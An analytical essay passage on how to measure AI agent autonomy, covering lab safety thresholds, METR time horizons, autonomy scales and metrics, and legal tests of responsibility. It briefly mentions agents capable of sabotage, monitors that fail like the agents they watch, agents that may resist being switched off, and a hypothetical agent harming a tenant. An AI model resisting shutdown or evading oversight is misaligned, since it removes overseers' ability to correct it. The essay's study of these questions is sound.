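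The new threshold has also been hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026), which tested that model before its release, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

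METR had meanwhile examined Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

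A model can meet this threshold without anyone giving it autonomy. Suppose a laboratory's models could do all its research, but its managers require a person to approve every experiment. The models pass the replacement test but have little autonomy. If another laboratory lets a weak agent run its own experiments for a month, that agent has a great deal of autonomy but falls far short of the threshold.

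The condition about what caused the doubling resembles a contribution test. It requires separating AI's contribution to the progress from that of new staff and new chips, much as the second Pannu factor compares one contribution with the whole invention. But it asks a yes-or-no question about a whole company's progress, so it doesn't grade any particular agent or any particular use of one.

Another threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers how people use an AI system as well as what the system can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later. Reliance and access are facts about use, and Anthropic labels the column "Capability or usage threshold". But the threshold has no graded levels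 for how much people rely on a system or how often they check its work.

Other companies have set similar thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. These thresholds are also levels of ability, although OpenAI's can be met while people are still doing research.

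Feng and colleagues criticise Anthropic's and DeepMind's frameworks for treating autonomous completion of a task as pass or fail. An agent that can earn money entirely by itself poses similar risks to one that fails when left alone but succeeds as soon as its user clicks "approve" once. Such a framework might still class the first as more dangerous.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely cited measures of what agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent the same tasks, with six runs at each, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

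P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the agent's time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance of success on average, but its chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

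Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to keep measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

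One reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks with reliable human times. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling rate barely changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness matters less for a scale that only has to rank agents.

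*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They did worse when METR asked them to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year before.

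None of these figures measures autonomy. METR warns against reading the horizon as the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. More importantly, the agent works without human help in every run, so the results can't show how performance changes when people take part, or how much people take part in ordinary use.

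### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by how involved the human is. They illustrate this by imagining an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is always asked to help its user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent summarises a report or suggests a search when useful |
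| 2 | Collaborator | They divide up an agreed plan, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research but asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step confirmed |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its log and switch it off |

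This scale separates uses of an agent that the law groups together. Under the control test, for example, the agent could resemble a contractor at levels 3, 4 and 5.

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
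2. If it falls short, the helper may do what a level 4 user does, such as approving or rejecting a step, and keeps a record of each involvement.
3. If it still falls short, the helper takes a larger part in each further round, moving down through the levels until the agent passes.
4. The evaluator reads the records from the successful round and assigns the level that best matches the help the agent received.

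An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down. Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure and report no results from it.

The procedure detects some design choices. An agent that has to stop for approval before every edit will get stuck in the first round and pass only once someone is there to approve. But the result also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a company leaves a mediocre agent to answer customers' emails with nobody watching. It would fail the first round and end up at level 3 or below because it needs help to do the job well, even though it gets none in practice. If the company then installed a better model and changed nothing else, the agent could rise to level 5. That is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' own view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.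 The result also depends on the pass mark. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone is at level 5 if the mark is 60%, but at a lower level if it is 90%.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, with evidence that it behaves at the claimed level and no higher. That body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or setting would require a renewal, since an agent that has just gained access to a database, for example, may have new reasons to ask for approval.

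A certificate would therefore involve an independent check, unlike the SAE levels for cars, which the manufacturer assigns. But it would still state only the agent's maximum level of autonomy. Claude Code's certificate would presumably have to cover auto mode, so it would be the same for someone who approves every edit as for the programmer who leaves it running and goes to lunch.

### Reading the code and counting the stops

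Peter Cihon and co-authors proposed a cheaper method in 2025, in which an inspector reads the code that runs an agent and scores it for the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. Nobody has to run the agent, which avoids the risk of it doing damage during a test. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary evaluation but object that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. For example, an inspector may find code that makes the agent wait for approval, but can't tell from it whether the user reads the request before approving it.

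Simple formulas could turn some of these observations into numbers. The first uses gates, meaning points where the agent cannot continue until a person approves:

Gate share = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

A purchasing agent might make five consequential decisions: which supplier to use, what price to accept, whether to sign, when to pay and whether to reorder. If a person has to approve the signature and the payment, the gate share is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. A lower share means more autonomy. The share falls when the programmer switches to auto mode, because most of the gates disappear.

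The gate share also depends heavily on what counts as a consequential decision. If the agent splits one payment into ten and each needs approval, the share rises from 2 ÷ 5 (0.4) to 11 ÷ 14 (about 0.79), with no increase in real supervision. Every gate also counts equally, however carelessly the person approves.

The second formula measures how much an agent achieves with limited help:

C(k) = tasks completed with at most k human interventions ÷ tasks attempted

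C(0) is the agent's success rate when it works alone, as in METR's tests. C(1) is its success rate when a person can step in once. Feng and colleagues' two money-making agents would have very different C(0) values but similar C(1) values, which would show that they differ by one click.

However, the ranking can depend on k. For example, one agent might complete 50% of its tasks alone and 55% with up to three interventions, while another completes 30% alone and 80% with up to three. An evaluator could publish results for several values of k, but if a safety framework requires a single level, its developers would have to choose one value of k.

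Gate share measures how much autonomy people have given an agent, while C(k) measures how well the agent could manage with little help, which is a form of capability. An agent with a low gate share and a low C(0) deserves attention because people are leaving it alone with work it often gets wrong.

### What people do with deployed agents

After release, a company can watch how people use its agents. Anthropic's February 2026 study of turn length, automatic approval and interruptions used two kinds of data. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, and it analysed 500,000 of them to compare how often the agent and its users stopped the work. The nearly one million actions that Claude scored for autonomy and risk came from software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could not reliably connect them into sessions.

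A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so its turns are shorter even if nobody supervises it more closely. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled within weeks, or because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

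The reasons for stopping are better evidence of who is in charge than the number of stops. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval in 11%. When users interrupted, they did so to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A count of interruptions therefore doesn't distinguish users who are redirecting the work from those who have lost patience.

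Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because staff trusted the agent more or because it needed less help.

In the data from other companies' software, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high because Claude classified the actions, and in manual checks it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there but was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved. But a customer may review the work later, in a part of its system that Anthropic can't see.

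The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test results more easily than in law or medicine. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Since August 2026, many new sessions have started in auto mode, so automatic approval is probably much more common now.

Anthropic concluded that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This standard would have the same weakness as the control test if it were used to measure autonomy, because a user who can interrupt at any time but never looks at the screen would count as in control.

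### What a legal test could add

Suppose two programmers each leave an agent to work for 40 minutes and accept the result. One has written ten pages specifying every function. The other has typed, "Build me something to track my expenses." Turn length, gate share and number of interventions are the same in both cases, although the first programmer made most of the important decisions and the second made almost none. The patent test for conception can distinguish the two cases. Patent law also disregards trivial contributions, whereas in a count of interventions a note about spelling counts as much as an order to abandon the whole plan. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions does examine who makes the decisions, so direct measurement can also take this into account.

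In a lawsuit, an opponent also has a reason to examine the evidence, as Digger Specialties had with the railing patents. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated research, collected most of the evidence and decided when it had met the threshold. It did give METR extensive access to its internal data, which is more scrutiny than most companies accept. But the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had that evidence redacted, saying it risked helping other developers move faster.

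An evaluator can apply the patent test's question about who made the important decisions to any log that includes the user's instructions. Reproducing the scrutiny of a lawsuit is harder, because it requires giving the log to someone who would benefit from proving the company wrong.

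## The argument that the tests fail when a system uses its own judgment

Asking who made the important decisions in a log only makes sense if each decision came from either the person or the agent. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this is often untrue with modern agents. If they are right, an evaluator could have a complete log, and an opponent strongly motivated to find flaws in it, and still be unable to say how much the person contributed. The tests in copyright, patent and agency law would then all fail for the same reason.

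### How the contributions become entangled

The argument starts from the difference between an unpredictable result and unpredictable conduct. A person using an image generator can't predict exactly what the picture will look like, but knows that the generator will produce one. The person writes prompts and picks from the results, and the machine draws. Mukherjee and Chang therefore regard the authorship of *Zarya of the Dawn* as a relatively clear case.

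An agent also chooses what to do next. Its behaviour has been described as stochastic, dynamic and adaptive. It is stochastic because chance affects each step, so small differences early in a run can lead to very different results. It is dynamic because the agent interprets each instruction in light of the whole session so far. It is adaptive because the agent picks up a user's preferences from their reactions, even if the user never states them.

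In one of their examples, a scholar uses an agent for legal research. Her earlier prompts emphasised comparative constitutional law, and the agent starts adding foreign law to its reports without being asked. Suppose a foreign judgment gives her an idea, and she builds her next instructions around it. The agent introduced the judgment only because of her earlier prompts, and she wouldn't have written the new instructions without the agent. By the tenth round, there may be no good answer to where the central idea came from.

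Mukherjee and Chang don't think better logs would help, because a log records what each side wrote but not how the model turned the scholar's reactions into a suggestion. They also reject a compromise that would apply one rule to work that a court can divide and another to work that it can't. Someone would first have to decide which kind of work it was, and it's unclear whether a single entangled passage would be enough to put a whole report in the second group.

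The entanglement causes a different problem in each area of law. In copyright, the scholar has to prove which expression is hers, and she loses any she can't. Reversing the burden would make her opponent prove that she contributed nothing to an idea, which is just as hard. In patent law, an agent's insight may reflect feedback from one researcher or from a whole team. In cases about harm, courts can usually rely on either the user's control or the manufacturer's ability to foresee the problem, but an agent that chooses its own methods weakens both.

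The examples are less convincing than the reasoning. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang call the causes an "inextricable blend" of the system's limitations and the safety driver's negligence. Yet the US National Transportation Safety Board separated them, naming the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listing Uber's poor safety procedures and the system's failure to recognise the pedestrian as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the blame fell on the driver. That may have been unfair, but the reason wasn't that nobody could trace the causes. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their argument rests on capabilities that are "still crystallizing", and they report no experiment in which people tried to separate the contributions and failed.

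### Treating both contributions as equivalent

The proposed remedy is a principle called functional equivalence. If reasonable record-keeping still leaves the origin of a result unclear, the law should treat the human and machine contributions as equivalent when deciding who gets the rights and who is liable. The person who organised the work would get credit for all of it, and machines would get no rights.

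In copyright, the law would presume that the organiser is the author. To qualify for this presumption, the organiser would have to keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a person had reviewed and approved the final version. An opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the machine had produced the work entirely on its own.

In patent law, the inventors would be the people who directed the search, verified the result and reduced it to practice, even if the AI system produced the crucial idea. They would have to tell the patent office about the system's part and explain how to reproduce the invention. These rules would require new legislation in the United States.

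Mukherjee and Chang would make developers strictly liable for harm in high-risk fields and extend the liability of organisations that deploy AI systems. Companies that tested and monitored their systems properly would owe less. Funds like the American scheme for vaccine injuries could pay for common, smaller harms without anyone having to prove what caused them.

The remedy may assign ownership sensibly, but it can't grade autonomy, because it removes the need to establish who did what. A scholar who rewrote every paragraph and one who only approved the final draft would own their reports on the same terms. Mukherjee and Chang compare their copyright rule to the British one about "arrangements necessary", and both rules have this weakness as measures of autonomy. Their rule also requires a little of the measurement it is meant to replace, since a court must still recognise purely autonomous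 work.

### Courts already deal with mixed contributions

Contributions also become entangled when people work together. Two scientists who have collaborated for ten years shape each other's ideas, and neither can always say who thought of what. Courts already handle entangled contributions. In most American states, a jury can assign 70% of the fault for a crash to one driver and 30% to the other. Courts also identify joint inventors without working out the exact size of each contribution.

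Mukherjee and Chang have a good answer to this for ownership. Courts can often avoid separating human contributions because the contributors can share the right. American joint authors own equal shares unless they agree otherwise. But an AI system can't be a joint author or inventor, so the court has to decide whether the human's part was enough by itself, and the whole right may depend on that decision.

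Their answer matters less to an evaluator, who has no right to award and needs only a rough ranking. Mukherjee and Chang themselves suggest how to produce one. They propose collecting large numbers of logs and estimating each side's contribution statistically, for example with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. For one person and one agent:

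Person's share = ½ × [P + (B − A)]

Here P is the value of what the person produces alone, A is the value of what the agent produces alone and B is the value of their joint work. If the scholar's report would score 30 alone, the agent's would score 70 alone and their joint report scores 90, her share is ½ × (30 + (90 − 70)) = 25 points out of 90, or about 28%. Because chance affects what the agent does, an evaluator would run it many times and use the average.

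This weakens the claim that attribution is impossible, but the number doesn't measure autonomy. Suppose the company installs a better model that scores 85 alone and 95 with the scholar's help. Her share falls to 20 points out of 95, or about 21%, even if she supervises as before. The method credits the agent for its capability, whether or not anyone supervised it.

### A theorem about responsibility

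*The Accountability Horizon*, by Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga, reaches a similar conclusion by mathematics. Their theorem applies to groups of people and AI agents that contain a feedback loop, in which an agent's output affects what a person does and the person's response affects the agent. It starts with four axioms that any fair division of responsibility should satisfy:

- **Attributability:** only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
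- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen that type of outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1, so no responsibility is left over.

Two scores from 0 to 1 describe each agent. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's:

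Epistemic autonomy = 1 − (information shared by the two sets of beliefs ÷ total uncertainty in the agent's beliefs)

Multiplying the two scores gives the agent's compound autonomy, c. If a loop contains several agents, the theorem uses the lowest value. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that nobody in it can foresee these with a probability above 1 − c. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's share can exceed 1 − c either. If the smallest such loop has n participants, together they can bear at most n × (1 − c). People outside the loop can't take the rest, because they didn't cause the outcome. The shares therefore can't reach 1 when

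c > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of one person and one agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scores 0.8 for executive autonomy and 0.7 for epistemic autonomy, c is 0.56, which is above the threshold. The person and the agent can then each bear at most 0.44 of the responsibility, or 0.88 between them, so the remaining 0.12 belongs to nobody.

The threshold rises to about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. Groups without such a loop have no threshold. Extra audits don't help if the scores stay the same, but making the agent's beliefs easier to predict does, because it lowers the epistemic score. If that score fell from 0.7 to 0.6, c would be 0.48 and the four axioms would no longer conflict.

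The theorem assumes that each agent's behaviour is, at least approximately, a mixture of what a human would do and what the agent would do by itself. It also assumes that participants can foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if they affect it, and that the feedback dies down until the group settles into a single stable pattern. The model keeps people's behaviour fixed within each round of decisions, whereas in Mukherjee and Chang's account people change in response to the agent.

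Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. The check used the theorem's own formulas to calculate how much responsibility was left over, so it shows the calculations are consistent. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model fits real systems. Nobody has yet estimated the scores for agents in commercial use.

### Responsibility without foresight

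The foreseeability axiom is much stricter than the law. Suppose a driver reads a message for two seconds, creating a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting someone, and hits a cyclist. The axiom limits her share of the responsibility to 0.01%. A court could easily hold her fully liable, because it asks whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not whether the harm was likely. Applied literally, the axiom would leave most of the responsibility for ordinary accidents unassigned, even when no AI is involved. The proof that a fair division exists below the threshold avoids this result by assuming that the participants' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1.

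It is also doubtful that not knowing an agent's beliefs leaves a supervisor with little foresight of its behavior. The supervisor can still correctly expect an error that happens in nine runs out of ten.

Much of the law on harm does not use the foreseeability axiom. Under vicarious liability, an employer, such as a surgeon's hospital, pays for an employee's mistake even if it could not have foreseen it. Under strict liability, a company pays no matter how careful it was. If several defendants cause a harm that nobody can divide, a court can make each of them liable for all of it, so the shares need not add up to 1.

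Tibebu and Shemtaga allow for this. In their account, a society can have any two of three things: high autonomy, responsibility that follows each participant's causal role and foresight, and responsibility that is fully assigned. Strict liability keeps the first and third by partly loosening the link between responsibility and each participant's role and foresight. A society could also leave some responsibility unassigned. If it accepted assigning only 80% of responsibility, the threshold for one person and one agent would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the agent in the example would fall below it.

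The theorem therefore shows at most that, to assign responsibility for what agents do above the threshold, courts must hold someone liable for more than they could have foreseen. It doesn't prove that courts will be unable to do so. That liability seems easier to justify for a company that profits from the agent than for the employee who happened to be watching it.

### When nobody wrote the rule

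In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency, judges traced a machine's decision to a person. B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote its trading program in June 2016. According to Quimbee's case summary, *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he included "deep prices" very favourable to B2C2 to cover the risks of an uncertain market. A software fault at the exchange, Quoine, later produced trades that gave B2C2 a windfall. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

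Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew. But computers had made these contracts, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The trial judge looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program, in a passage quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*

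A four-judge majority of the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 that Quoine was liable, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). They reasoned that such programs stay within the programmer's limits and generally do only what he programmed them to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains. They also extended the relevant period, so that the programmer's knowledge counts from programming until the contract is formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*.

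This reasoning suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. *B2C2* leaves open how to treat other systems, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up that question. If an agent works out its own prices, no person has set them in the code, and the developer of the underlying model probably doesn't know about the trade.

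Some of the reasoning could still apply to a learning system. If the deployer gave the agent a minimum price, a court could ask why the deployer chose it, as it did with Boonen's deep prices. And because knowledge counts until the contract is formed, a deployer who noticed the agent exploiting a fault and let it continue might well have the required knowledge.

The case is harder if the agent finds the fault when nobody is watching. The court could trace the trades back to the deployer, find that the deployer knew nothing about them, and still decide the case. The side that wants to undo the contract normally has to prove what the other side knew, so it would probably lose and the trades would stand. The ruling would settle who keeps the money without establishing how much the agent had decided for itself.

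### Control that exists only on paper

Under the control test, an employer's right to direct a worker counts even if the employer never uses it. Employers can enforce this right with human workers by rewarding, watching and dismissing them. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that all three methods may work badly on AI agents.

Bonuses and fines work on people because people care about money. An AI agent doesn't by default, and making it care would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. An agent often causes harm because it can't do the task, not because it is disloyal.

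Monitoring agents is difficult because they work very fast and in large numbers, and some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge. Checking everything would also defeat the purpose of delegating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

Enforcement has similar limits. An agent doesn't fear prison or a bad reputation. The deployer can switch it off, but that may be expensive if a business depends on the agent. Some agents may also be able to resist being switched off.

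If Kolt is right, a deployer could have the full legal right to control an agent but very little actual control over it. A test based on that right would then understate the agent's autonomy. Kolt also quotes a warning that liability based on control would reward operators for supervising less, though some statutes now stop operators from using an agent's autonomy as a defence.

One reply is that the law can target companies, which do respond to financial incentives. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. If an agent's developer has to pay the fines, it doesn't matter much that they don't deter the agent itself.

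A second reply is that an agent can be hard to steer without being hard to observe. Kolt notes that developers can make agents log their activities automatically and in detail, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with human workers. These logs may not explain why an agent acted, but they can show whether anyone intervened. Kolt's argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on control than to measuring it.

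### Failed attribution as a signal

Someone who accepts the whole argument could still try to use it to measure autonomy. If the tests work for simple tools but fail when a system uses its own judgement, then perhaps the failure is itself a sign of high autonomy. An evaluator would apply a contribution test and put the agent at the top of the autonomy scale whenever the test gave no answer.

Three ways of using the scholar's research agent show the difficulty.

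| What the scholar does | The agent's autonomy | Can an evaluator separate the contributions? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictates every search and every sentence | Low | Yes, nearly everything is hers |
| Exchanges ideas and revisions with the agent for three weeks | Moderate | Often not |
| Types one line and returns when the report is finished | High | Yes, nearly everything is the agent's |

Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that attribution fails in the middle cases, where a person and an agent both contribute. The entanglement they describe comes from repeated feedback, which means the person is still involved. The proposed rule would therefore rank the three-week collaboration as more autonomous than the report that the agent wrote alone.

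An exception is an agent that has learned the scholar's preferences over a year. Even a report it wrote from one line might reflect her influence in ways nobody could trace, so attribution could fail while she was away and the agent's autonomy was high. But this makes failed attribution harder to interpret, because it could result from either a close collaboration or an agent working alone.

Attribution can also fail because evidence is missing, as with the prompts that Jason Allen never disclosed. That kind of failure is not evidence of how independently Midjourney worked.

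Under the theorem, the unassigned share of responsibility depends on the size of the loop as well as on compound autonomy, so it is a less precise signal of an agent's autonomy than it first seems. The share grows as compound autonomy rises above the threshold. With one person and one agent, it is 12% when c is 0.56 and 80% when c is 0.9. But if the first agent's work had to pass through a second reviewer before returning to it, the loop would have three participants and the share would drop to zero, although the agent's scores were unchanged. The theorem also produces no unassigned share for an agent that works with no human in the loop.

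The theorem's scores also do not measure human involvement. An agent that ran alone for a month and did only what its supervisor would have approved would score zero for executive autonomy. The unassigned share is calculated from these scores, so an evaluator would have to measure the scores first and would learn nothing new about the agent from the share.

Failed attribution could still be useful if a safety framework treated an agent as highly autonomous unless the company could show what people decided. Companies would then have a reason to keep good records, and they could not get a lower autonomy level by hiding logs. The drawback is that some closely supervised agents would face stricter safeguards than they need, including those whose users worked with them so closely that nobody could tell who contributed what.

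## The argument that the law assigns responsibility and does not measure autonomy

A court can decide who owns the scholar's report, and who pays if it libels someone, even if it cannot separate her ideas from her agent's. Supporters of the fourth view argue that courts use contribution tests to decide who owns a work or pays for harm it causes, not to measure how independently the software acted, so a test that leaves the agent's share unknown has not failed.

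The best evidence for this view comes from rules that give the same result however independent the software is.

### Software as its user's instrument

The Restatement (Third) of Agency has contained such a rule since 2006. One of its comments, which Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way its designer never anticipated, agency law treats its user like the user of any other faulty tool. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic, which would relieve the user of responsibility.

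Contract law has a similar rule. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently" to start an action or respond to electronic records, without a person's review. Section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

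Suppose that for one month a shop owner approves every order her purchasing agent drafts. The next month she lets it place 300 orders of the same kind overnight without reviewing each one. The agent has become far more autonomous, but she has to pay the suppliers in both months.

These rules date from a time of simpler software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) point out that earlier software agents had a finite set of possible responses, whereas agents built on language models have no obvious limit on theirs. They still regard AI agents as software and oppose applying agency law to them directly. They would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for example by restricting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other programs.

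A recent American case treated a modern agent much as DeMott would. Perplexity's browser assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and in March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon.

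As Wu explains, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on where the software ran, although the court also observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The assistant worked through the browser on the user's computer, so Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges left open what would happen if a provider had more control. An agent that ran on the provider's servers might therefore get a different result, even if it were equally autonomous.

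### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

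In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

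The tribunal applied the same rule to the chatbot as to a static page, which has no autonomy. It also knew almost nothing about the software, because Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot could have been a language model composing its own sentences or a script with stock answers. The ruling is good evidence for the fourth view because the tribunal assigned responsibility without any of the facts needed to place the chatbot on an autonomy scale. It carries little weight as precedent, though, because it was a small-claims case in which the airline barely explained its own argument.

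### What California's AB 316 bars and what it allows

California has since written a version of this rule into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried this defence, but the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it.

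The California statute defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so lawmakers recognised that autonomy comes in degrees. They barred the defence regardless of how autonomous the system is.

They did not bar all evidence about autonomy, however. The version the committee analysed in June 2025 contained only the prohibition. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, objected that courts might use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence of causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly protects those three kinds of evidence.

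In a hypothetical case, a landlord uses an agent to run the heating in a block of flats. On a freezing night the agent shuts down the boiler to save fuel, and a tenant develops hypothermia and sues. The table shows how AB 316 would probably treat five arguments by the landlord.

| The landlord's argument | Treatment under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent shut down the boiler by itself, so I am not responsible | Barred |
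| The boiler had already broken before the agent acted | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| The agent ran for two winters, and passed tests in cold weather, without doing this | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The supplier's update removed the step where my engineer approved shutdowns, and nobody told me | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| The agent is so independent that nobody could have foreseen what it would do | Unclear |

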